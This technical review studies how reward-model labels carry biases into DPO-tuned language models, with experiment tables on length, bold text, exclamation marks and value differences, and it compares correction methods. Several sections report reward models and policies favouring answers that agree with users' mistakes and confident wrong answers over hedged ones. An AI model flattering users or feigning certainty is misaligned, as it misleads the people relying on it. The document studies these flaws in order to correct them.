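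A formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, helps to explain why fresh answers matter. It applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, and gives the change in the trait's share under the ideal policy:

Change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference model's answers that have the trait. The terms m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is small for a rare trait and largest when half the answers have it.

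Pool labelling has a similar limit, because a labeller can only reward bold text if some answers in the pool contain it. If every answer has the same 0.4% chance of containing bold text, only 2% of five-answer pools will include any. This rises to 19% of pools when the chance is 4.2%, and to 79% when it is 26.9%. In a fixed set of pairs, bold text stays as rare throughout training as it was in the starting model's answers. With fresh answers, each round gives the labeller more pairs in which bold text can win. The growth slows once nearly all answers contain bold text, because few pairs then differ in it.

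Updating the reference model can also amplify a labeller's bias. Zhang and colleagues replaced it after each round with the newly tuned policy, so the next round could move just as far again. In the ideal case, three rounds reweight the original model by exp(3r/β) instead of exp(r/β), as if β were a third as large. With β at 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.4 for a format would then multiply the odds of that format by about 160,000 instead of 55.

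Repeated rounds amplify real quality in the same way. The length-controlled win rate rose from 20.7% after the first round to 33.1% after the third. But some of that gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge, favours bold text and lists.

### Formatting with ordinary labellers

The three labellers that Shinoda and colleagues compared had no planted biases. The table covers the Gemma policies from their pool-labelling experiment, tested on MT-Bench. Each percentage is the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer had more of the feature, excluding pairs with equal counts.

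| Labeller | Chose more bold | Bold marks per answer | Chose more exclamation marks | Exclamation marks per answer | Paragraph breaks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 14.8 | – | 0.42 | 7.8 |
| GRM | 65% | 21.2 | 68% | 0.50 | 8.6 |
| FsfairX | 67% | 18.6 | 52% | 0.24 | 7.9 |
| INF | 67% | 19.8 | 65% | 0.39 | 8.1 |

Each bold phrase has a mark at either end, so the average answer went from about seven bold phrases to between nine and eleven. Much of this increase came with longer answers. The number of marks per 1,000 characters rose from 11.2 to 11.6 with FsfairX's labels and 11.8 with INF's. Only GRM's labels made bold text clearly denser, at 13.8 marks per 1,000 characters, although GRM chose the answer with more bold text no more often than the other two did. Paragraph breaks increased less than length did, so the average paragraph became longer.

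Exclamation marks nearly halved after training on FsfairX's labels, even though FsfairX chose the answer with more of them slightly over half the time. The edited pairs, which held content equal, were a better guide to this change, as FsfairX preferred the version without exclamation marks in 71.5% of them. However, an average of 0.42 is only 67 exclamation marks across 160 answers, so a few answers with many exclamation marks could change it noticeably.

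Even a strong preference for Markdown in the labels may barely change the policy's formatting. Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train models on MultiPref, a dataset of fixed pairs labelled by 227 people. Answers with Markdown, the markup that produces bold text and lists, beat answers without it about 73% of the time, and much longer answers beat shorter ones equally often. DPO lengthened the answers of a half-billion-parameter model by 96 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. In an eight-billion-parameter model, answers grew by 68 tokens and the Markdown share hardly changed.

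Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the Markdown share for length, so it excludes formatting that only accompanied longer answers. It also does not count extra formatting in answers that already had some. The preference did appear in the policies' implicit rewards, which predicted the human labels about seven percentage points better on pairs that differed in Markdown than on other pairs. A policy can therefore learn to score formatted answers higher without writing many more of them.

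### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for it, using only questions for which the model gave the correct answer its highest score. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model favoured it. An ideal reward model would agree with the suggestion only when it was right, and would always do so then.

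| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The reward model Skywork-Llama-8B led the published RewardBench 2 table, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out the problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions for which each reward model had identified the right answer before the user suggested a wrong one, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors either.

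To measure the bias toward agreement in whole answers, Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a false belief and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, adding candidates increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others. Labels from such a model would therefore push DPO toward agreement on some prompts and away from it on others, and the overall effect would depend on the mix of prompts. A policy tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model, but the experiments did not include DPO.

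Studies of DPO policies have produced conflicting results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open language model. A GPT judge labelled some of the training pairs. Others were labelled by delta learning, Geng and colleagues' method of always preferring the stronger model's answer. Compared with the full dataset, the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase in sycophantic agreement, while the delta-learning pairs alone produced a larger increase.

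The same study trained 15 policies on answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen answers was compared with the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the policy became. A rule that labels answers only by which model wrote them can therefore pass on sycophancy by consistently favouring the more sycophantic model.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models and found that preference tuning was not the main cause. Agreement with users' mistakes was already high before any instruction training. Preference tuning lowered it in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3. DPO raised agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 and 2.2 in OLMo 3, but a later reinforcement-learning stage added 11.7 in OLMo 3.

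The two studies must have measured different behaviour in OLMo 3. The 3.3-point rise is a relative increase of 5.5%, which implies a rate of about 60% before DPO, and that rate could not double. Neither study compares DPO policies trained on labels from more and less sycophantic reward models, so how much of a reward model's sycophancy a policy inherits is still unclear.

### Hedging, position and familiar writing styles

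Fein and colleagues also found that the same five reward models all preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt in front. When the right answer included the expression of doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on labels with this bias could make a policy sound certain when it isn't.

The reward models were also sensitive to where the correct option appeared in a list, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. This resemblance effect could matter most in datasets such as UltraFeedback, where the answers to a prompt come from different models. Fein and colleagues did not train policies on any of these scores.

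### Values from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built on rather than from the human labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "freedom") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

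Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In an earlier test of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model's top answers were variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model's were variants of "Freedom". The original language models' word probabilities showed the same difference, even before instruction training.

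Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings to test whether preference data removes the gap between them. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

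The Llama and Gemma versions in the GRM series, which includes the GRM labeller above, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These reward models keep the base model's text-generating layer and train with a penalty that preserves its abilities, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

No one appears to have shown this difference in a DPO policy. Christian and colleagues expect it to affect tuned language models, but they trained only reward models. Most preference pairs contain long answers, so a slight bias towards "freedom" over "love" may rarely decide which answer scores higher. The policy also starts with its own base model's values, which could hide or offset those of the labeller.

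There is stronger evidence that DPO can absorb a social preference from labels. In Ferrara and colleagues' planted-bias experiment, names signalled gender and race. Two thirds of the simulated annotators favoured one racial group and the rest leaned against it, yet the half-billion-parameter policy's use of that group's names rose from 52% to 99%.

To test directly for inherited values, researchers could relabel the same pairs with matched Llama and Gemma reward models published by Christian and colleagues, then tune one policy on each set of labels. They would need to examine the policies' answers as well as the training pairs, because Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a labeller's labels can carry traits unrelated to the text being judged.

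## Correcting labels for length and other biases

The cheapest way to correct a biased labeller is to adjust its scores before they become labels. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

Corrected score = r(x, y) − α · |y|

Here |y| is the length of the answer. A common choice for α is 0.001, so an answer of 2,000 characters loses 2 points. The deduction doesn't depend on how biased the reward model is, so if the model has no length bias, the penalty introduces a bias towards short answers.

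Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the bias from the scores themselves. They treat each score as a true score plus a bonus that depends only on length. If true quality is unrelated to length on average, any tendency of longer answers to score higher must come from the bonus. The correction therefore subtracts the average score that the reward model gives to answers of each length, r̄:

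Corrected margin = [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − [ r̄(|y₁|) − r̄(|y₂|) ]

To estimate r̄, Huang and colleagues fit a separate line around each length, giving more weight to answers close to that length and less to outlying scores. The method requires enough answers near each length and a bonus that changes gradually with length. It needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

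In this invented pair, the longer answer has the higher raw score:

| | 2,400 characters | 1,400 characters | Margin for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.9 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| Average score at that length | 1.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Score after calibration | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Score after a penalty of 0.001 per character | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The longer answer wins by 0.3, but answers of its length usually beat answers of the other length by 0.6. It is therefore weaker for its length than the shorter answer, and calibration reverses the label. The penalty also reverses it, but deducts a full point for the extra 1,000 characters, more than the 0.6 that the scores justify. If another reward model's scores were ten times as large, the same penalty would be too weak. It would reduce a margin of +3 to +2 and leave the longer answer ahead, while calibration would still reverse the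 label. Huang and colleagues found that the standard penalty worked for most reward models but had no effect on one, which they attribute to such differences in scale.

Calibration's weak point is its assumption that longer answers are no better on average. Suppose they are better, and quality accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 difference in average scores. The bias is then only 0.2, and the longer answer should still win by 0.1. Calibration subtracts the full 0.6 and so gets the label wrong. A developer can instead subtract part of the estimated bonus, but can't tell from the scores how much to subtract.

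Calibration also pools the answers to all prompts, although much of the link between length and score comes from differences between prompts. Suppose scores rise by one point per 1,500 characters across the whole dataset but not at all among answers to the same prompt. Calibration would subtract 0.2 points from an answer 300 characters longer than its rival, so labels that had no length bias would now favour shorter answers.

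Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they applied the calibration to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, where DPO makes its comparisons, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Subtracting each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve would avoid the problem.

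### DPO with corrected scores

Both main tests of these corrections use pool labelling. Huang and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on pairs drawn from five stored answers per prompt, with two reward models as labellers. Labelling with calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. DPO lowered the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, in the worst case from 63.7 to 55.3. Both the penalty and calibration reduced this loss.

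Shinoda and colleagues used the same stored answers to compare the penalty and calibration with their own method, which edits the reward model's neurons. They measured each answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt's wording. They then used 500 examples to find the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scored a new answer, they replaced those neurons' activations with their median values, which removed the information they carried about features such as length and bold text. The edit covered 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

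In the autumn-leaves example, this corrected the label. FsfairX had scored the answer with the invented hormone slightly higher than the correct one, but after the edit it scored that answer at −3.1250 and the correct one at −3.0625.

The table shows AlpacaEval results after DPO, with length in characters. Before DPO, Llama's answers averaged 1,968 characters and Gemma's 1,507.

| Labeller | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Llama, length | Gemma, length-controlled | Gemma, raw | Gemma, length |
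|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 1,779 |
| GRM, penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 | 61.5% | 50.0% | 1,400 |
| GRM, calibration | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 | 59.9% | 55.6% | 1,659 |
| GRM, edited neurons | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 | 59.2% | 56.6% | 1,739 |
| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 | 55.3% | 58.6% | 1,931 |
| FsfairX, penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 | 61.0% | 54.6% | 1,611 |
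| FsfairX, calibration | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 | 60.6% | 51.3% | 1,522 |
| FsfairX, edited neurons | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 | 57.8% | 60.5% | 1,923 |

The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 3 to 7 points in all four settings and lowered the raw win rate by about as much. With GRM on Llama, the length-controlled rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5% and the raw rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. The penalised GRM chose the longer answer in only 26% of pairs, down from 55%, so a mild preference for length became a strong preference for brevity. Training on these labels made Llama's answers a fifth shorter than before any DPO. The judge chose these shorter answers less often as written, and the length-controlled rate estimates how often it would choose them at equal length. People would have to compare the answers to settle which rate is more accurate.

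Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by 1 to 2 points with GRM, which had less bias to remove, and by about 5 points with FsfairX. These gains are smaller than those Huang and colleagues reported, possibly because the two teams used different training settings and different versions of GRM.

Editing neurons raised both win rates in three of the four settings. In the fourth, GRM on Gemma, the raw win rate fell from 57.2% to 56.6%. The edit barely changed the length of the answers, and the edited FsfairX still chose the longer answer in 63% of pairs, so the gains didn't come mainly from reduced verbosity.

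Some of the improvement may also be chance. When Shinoda and colleagues edited FsfairX without changing the neurons for exclamation marks, about 100 of the 1,900, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 37.1%, compared with 39.5% for the full edit and 37.8% for no edit. Either the method is fragile because so few neurons matter that much, or training runs vary by two points or more, which is as large as most of the gains from editing.

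### Retraining the reward model

A developer who can retrain the reward model can remove the bias at its source. Among earlier methods, RRM adds training pairs to balance the data, and ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that RRM doesn't describe the form of the bias and that ODIN assumes a linear relation between length and score.

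Their own method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the relation. It starts by training an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network then sees only the length of each answer and learns to produce a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the sum of two terms:

Loss = | ρ( r, r̂ ) | − E log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

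Here r̂ is the small network's output and ρ is the correlation between the two. The first term pushes the reward model towards scores that length cannot predict, and the second keeps it accurate on the preference pairs. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the small one can track any length bias that remains. The curve the small network learned for the ordinary reward model was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would overcorrect most long answers.

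The DPO test of FiMi-RM is true relabelling. Zhao and colleagues took 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, kept both answers in each and replaced the human labels with those of four reward models. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on each set of labels, after supervised training, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the models before DPO:

| Labeller | Qwen, length-controlled | Qwen, raw | Qwen, characters | Gemma, length-controlled | Gemma, raw | Gemma, characters |
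|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.6% | 61.7% | 1,089 | 57.4% | 59.8% | 1,135 |
| Length penalty | 57.7% | 62.9% | 980 | 57.8% | 60.0% | 1,077 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 63.2% | 1,044 | 58.0% | 61.2% | 905 |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 67.3% | 757 | 59.5% | 61.6% | 773 |

Tuning on FiMi-RM's labels led to answers about 30% shorter than tuning on the ordinary reward model's labels. The prompts, answers and training settings were the same, so the labels are the most likely cause. This is strong evidence that a labeller's length bias reaches the tuned model even when the labeller isn't used to choose which answers are paired. Each figure appears to come from a single run, but the difference is large and appears in both models.

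Both win rates also rose, whereas the penalty in Shinoda and colleagues' experiment raised one and lowered the other. This may be because Zhao and colleagues compared each policy with its own starting model instead of GPT-4 Turbo, which may have put short answers at less of a disadvantage. Gemma gained only about two points on either measure. The comparison also didn't include a policy trained on the original human labels, so it shows that correcting a reward model helps but not whether the corrected model labels preferences better than people do.

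### Length-adjusted implicit rewards

A policy trained with DPO can label new answers using its own implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which uses these labels to continue training without an outside labeller. DICE samples several answers per prompt from the current policy, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and runs DPO again. In this form of pool labelling, the policy scores its own answers, so any bias it has learned can grow with each round.

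The length bias was severe. In the first round, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a length penalty from the implicit reward:

Adjusted reward = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − α · |y|

They try different values of α and keep the one that brings the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. With α at 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. That value is 23 times the common 0.001, but α means little without the scale of the scores. The search only re-pairs answers that already have scores, so it takes far less compute than training a policy for each candidate value.

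A target of zero average length difference is debatable, because it is right only if better answers are, on average, no longer than worse ones. Calibration relies on the same assumption in another form. Opposite biases on different kinds of prompt can also cancel out in the average.

DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for a model based on Zephyr and by 9.4 for one based on Llama 3. Those gains come from the whole method, which adjusts for length and also mixes in some of the original preference data to stop the policy from drifting too far. Chen and colleagues report that both were critical.

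### Debiased DPO with a small human sample

All of these corrections require the developer to name the bias first. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct for any systematic difference between AI and human labels, provided that people label a small sample of pairs. The AI labeller marks that sample too. The loss for their method, debiased DPO, is:

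Loss = (1/N) Σ_AI ℓ(ẑ) − (1/n) Σ_human w · [ ℓ(ẑ) − ℓ(z) ]

Here ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, ẑ is the AI label and z is the human label. The first sum runs over the N pairs with only AI labels. The second runs over the n pairs with both labels and estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. Subtracting that estimate should leave, on average, the loss that human labels would have given.

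Suppose the AI labeller chooses the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time and people choose it 55% of the time. The correction subtracts the 15-point difference, so the policy trains as if the longer answer had won 55% of the comparisons. If length were the only thing to learn, the ideal policy at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a longer answer by about 7, instead of about 4,800 without the correction.

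The weight w is needed when the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers come from different sources. It is the probability that the source of the AI-labelled answers would produce a given pair, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled answers would. A developer relabelling an existing dataset can avoid estimating w by having people label a random sample of its pairs, because w is then 1 for every pair.

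The theory behind the method makes several assumptions:

- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and some policy can represent the true reward exactly.
- Both sets of pairs have the same distribution of prompts.
- The human-labelled source could have produced any answer found in the AI-labelled data, and the weights are not too extreme.
- The implicit rewards have a fixed upper limit on their size.

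Under these assumptions, Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks as either set of labels grows. The part due to the human sample depends on ν/n, where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. An AI labeller that disagrees with humans half as often therefore needs about half as many human labels for the same precision. The bound also contains the factor 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability the reference model gives to any answer. That probability is tiny for answers of ordinary length, so the theorem shows which quantities matter but gives no usable estimate of the error.

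The limit on implicit rewards matters in practice. The two losses in the correction cancel when the AI and human labels agree. When the labels disagree and w is 1, the pair adds exactly −m/n to the loss, where m is the policy's implicit margin in favour of the answer that people chose. The gradient with respect to m stays constant as m grows, whereas it shrinks for an ordinary DPO pair. A large model that can memorise a few hundred disputed pairs could therefore lower the loss indefinitely by raising m on those pairs alone, so early stopping matters more here than in ordinary DPO.

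The experiments show moderate gains. For summarisation, Xia and colleagues used a small Qwen3 model as the AI labeller and deliberately adjusted it to favour longer summaries. It agreed with the target labels on 63% of pairs. The target labels came from the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, standing in for people, and covered 20% of the data. The comparison method was ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels. The figures are win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, according to two judges:

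| Training | Haiku as judge | GPT-6 Luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Debiased DPO | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| DPO on target labels only | 81.6% | 77.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The correction closed roughly 30% of the gap to fully clean labels according to Haiku and 40% according to GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training. With target labels for 5% of the pairs, about 740, the gain shrank to 2.4 points according to Haiku and 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna. In dialogue, where the AI labeller favoured answers it was likely to write itself, debiased DPO gained 2.6 and 1.6 points, each with a margin of error of 1.9.

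The AI labeller didn't pick the summaries from a larger pool, so these results concern the labels themselves. Win rates don't show whether the correction made the summaries shorter. Human crowdworkers label less consistently than Haiku, and their random errors would make the estimated correction noisier.

### Changing the loss

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how DPO learns from them. The penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO comes from charging for length in the original reinforcement-learning problem, which then maximises r(x, y) − α|y| instead of r(x, y). Solving for r as in the derivation of DPO gives:

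Loss = −E log σ( m + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) )

Here m is the usual implicit margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The added term accounts for part of the preference when the chosen answer is longer, so the policy has less to learn from that pair, and more to learn when the chosen answer is shorter.

For the invented pair with 2,400 and 1,400 characters, an α of 0.001 makes the added term equal to 1. The pair's weight in the first gradient step then falls from 0.50 to 0.27 if the longer answer is chosen, or rises to 0.73 if the shorter one is. The raw scores favour the longer answer, and the added term doesn't change that label, so the policy still learns to prefer the longer answer, only more slowly. Subtracting the same penalty from the scores would have reversed the label. With hard labels, the modified loss keeps falling as m grows, so long training can outweigh the length term.

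SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, uses equal token counts for both answers, and SimPO uses a per-token average. Both methods stop a longer answer from having more influence just because it has more tokens, but neither corrects the labels. If a reward model wrongly chooses the longer answer in 80% of close pairs, both losses still train the policy to favour whatever distinguishes the chosen answers, including continuing instead of ending the answer.

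*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* instead targets the reward model's internal representation of the answers. Its method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict from the representations of a pair whether the chosen answer is longer. The reward model then trains on its usual preference loss plus a penalty for how well the classifier does. The penalty compares the probability the classifier gives to the pair's true length label with the probability it gives to labels taken at random from other pairs. If the two probabilities are equal, the representation contains no usable information about which answer is longer.

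DIR was designed for reward models, but the same penalty can be added to the DPO loss. The study compared the result with plain DPO and with Park and colleagues' length term on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rates are against a base model, and length is in tokens:

| Loss | Llama-3-8B-SFT, win rate | Length | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.6% | 437 | 44.1% | 701 |
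| DPO with length term | 41.0% | 407 | 46.6% | 691 |
| DPO with DIR | 45.3% | 405 | 49.1% | 685 |

The length term and DIR shortened the answers by similar amounts, but DIR had the higher win rate. Every policy won fewer than half of its comparisons with the base model, though, so plain DPO was a weak baseline. DIR also raised the average on nine benchmarks from 64.9 to 66.0 for the instruction-tuned model. For the other model, the study reports an increase from 53.3 to 60.1, but the nine individual scores behind the 60.1 average 56.3, so the gain is about 3 points rather than nearly 7.

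The classifier can target any feature that a developer can label. To test formatting, the study added preference pairs containing bold text or lists to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues had done. An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while one trained with DIR chose them 51% and 52% of the time. In another test, the study inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the answers, mostly chosen ones. When it later added the phrase to wrong answers, the DIR model was 88.6% accurate and the ordinary model 82.6%. Both tests covered only reward models, so they don't show how much DIR would reduce sycophancy or formatting in a DPO policy.

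### Whether suppressing one bias strengthens another

Most of these methods correct one bias at a time. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift optimization pressure to another bias, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Features of answers tend to occur together, so reducing the reward for one also changes the relative reward for the others.

A length penalty can strengthen a reward model's bias against expressions of doubt. Suppose a caveat adds 100 characters to an answer, and the reward model already deducts 0.2 for sounding unsure. A length penalty of 0.001 per character deducts another 0.1. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of including the caveat are then multiplied by 0.05, instead of 0.14 without the length penalty. The answers become shorter as intended, but they also sound more certain.

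Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a Skywork reward model and three strengths of length penalty. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. These are the results without a penalty and with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
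|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 56% | 41% |

Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor the rate at which the model gave in to a user's objections changed significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

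It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have directly lowered accuracy by leaving the model less room to recall facts before answering. It was also severe. At 0.08 points per token, it was roughly 20 times the common penalty of 0.001 per character, although the comparison is inexact because the scores may be on different scales. A milder penalty might have done much less harm.

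There is less evidence from DPO. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, Gemma used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per MT-Bench answer after training on GRM's labels, 0.62 when the scores were calibrated for length and 0.66 when they were penalised for it. The penalty also raised the density of bold text from 13.8 to 15.3 marks per 1,000 characters. But the averages are based on only about 80 to 106 exclamation marks across 160 answers, and the penalised labels favoured exclamation marks less often than the original labels did. Neither feature became more common when FsfairX was the labeller.

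The link between length and sycophancy could matter more. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had described a conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A labeller with a length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic answers to such questions, even though sycophancy didn't increase measurably in the GRPO experiment.

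Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and benchmark results, and differ only in the reference model. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first case. In the second it improves quality but strengthens another bias, in the third it only moves the bias elsewhere, and in the fourth it lowers quality without affecting other biases. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer wouldn't help, because the trained policies write different answers.

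The theorem shows that these outcomes are possible, but not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough to confirm that a correction had improved the policy without increasing other biases. Twelve showed better policies but didn't measure whether other biases had grown. Even a study that tracked length, confidence and sycophancy in the tuned policy could rule out substitution only among those three.

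## Testing a relabelled dataset and the model trained on it

To find out what relabelling does to a policy, a developer can train several policies on the same pairs, from the same starting model and with the same settings, and change only the labels. Five sets of labels cover the main questions:

| Labels | What they isolate |
|---|---|
| Original human labels | The baseline for the other policies |
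| Reward model's labels | The effect of the reversed pairs, since all other labels match the human ones |
| Corrected reward model's labels | The effect of the correction |
| Random labels | What training does when the labels carry no information |
| Reward model's labels, all reversed | How much of the change follows the direction of the labels |

Suppose training on the reward model's labels makes answers 80 tokens longer than the starting model's, and training on the reversed labels makes them 40 tokens shorter. The average of the two changes, a gain of 20 tokens, doesn't depend on whether the labels are reversed, so it comes from training itself. The other 60 tokens come from the labels. As a check, training on random labels should also add about 20 tokens. The 60 tokens still include any extra length that better answers need, so the comparison also requires human labels and corrected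 scores.

The starting model must not depend on the labels either. Yeh and Li repeated the supervised training on the newly chosen answers, so their policies differed in both starting model and preference labels. Ferrara and colleagues instead trained one starting model per dataset and used it for every method and seed. Each of their DPO runs on a single A100 GPU took 70 to 150 minutes for a half-billion-parameter model and seven to nine hours for an eight-billion-parameter one. At that speed, training on five sets of labels with three seeds each would take 18 to 38 hours for the small model and about five days for the large one.

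Several seeds are necessary because random choices in training, such as the order of the pairs, affect the result. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each on pairs generated from school-level maths problems. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. The best variant averaged 4.1 points more, but even that wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Li also found a software fault that had made runs with different seeds identical, so a spread of exactly zero between seeds is a warning sign.

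*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* used a milder version of random labelling, flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds per rate. Policies trained with its modified loss won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. More wrong labels shouldn't produce a better policy, so the rise is probably due to chance, which suggests that chance can produce a gap of one or two points even after averaging three seeds.

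### Checking the labels before training

A developer can find many faults in new labels before training a model. One check is how often the labels match people's judgements on the disputed pairs. Another is how often the chosen answer is the longer one among the reversed pairs alone, which shows whether the reversals favour long answers.

In the invented dataset described earlier, relabelling with the reward model raised the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen only from 55% to 64%, but among the reversed pairs that share is 68%. Random reversals would give about 45% rather than 50%, because people had originally chosen the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and reversing those pairs makes the shorter answer the chosen one. With 250 reversals, the margin of error is about six points, so 68% is far too high to be due to chance.

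Pairs of almost equal length can make the result of this check less clear. Ferrara and colleagues therefore count an answer as long only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In MultiPref, 59% of the human judgements involve such a pair, and the longer answer wins 73% of them. Thresholds from 1.25 to 3 give similar results, between 71% and 74%.

Someone should also read a sample of the reversals without seeing either label. Half the sample should be reversals towards the longer answer and half towards the shorter. Suppose readers agree with the reward model on 40 of 50 reversals towards the shorter answer, but on only 30 of 50 towards the longer one. The difference is just over two standard errors, which suggests that the model's labels are less reliable when they favour the longer answer. Reading also reveals problems that counts don't show, such as a chosen answer that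 breaks a company's own rules.

### Length growth under human labels

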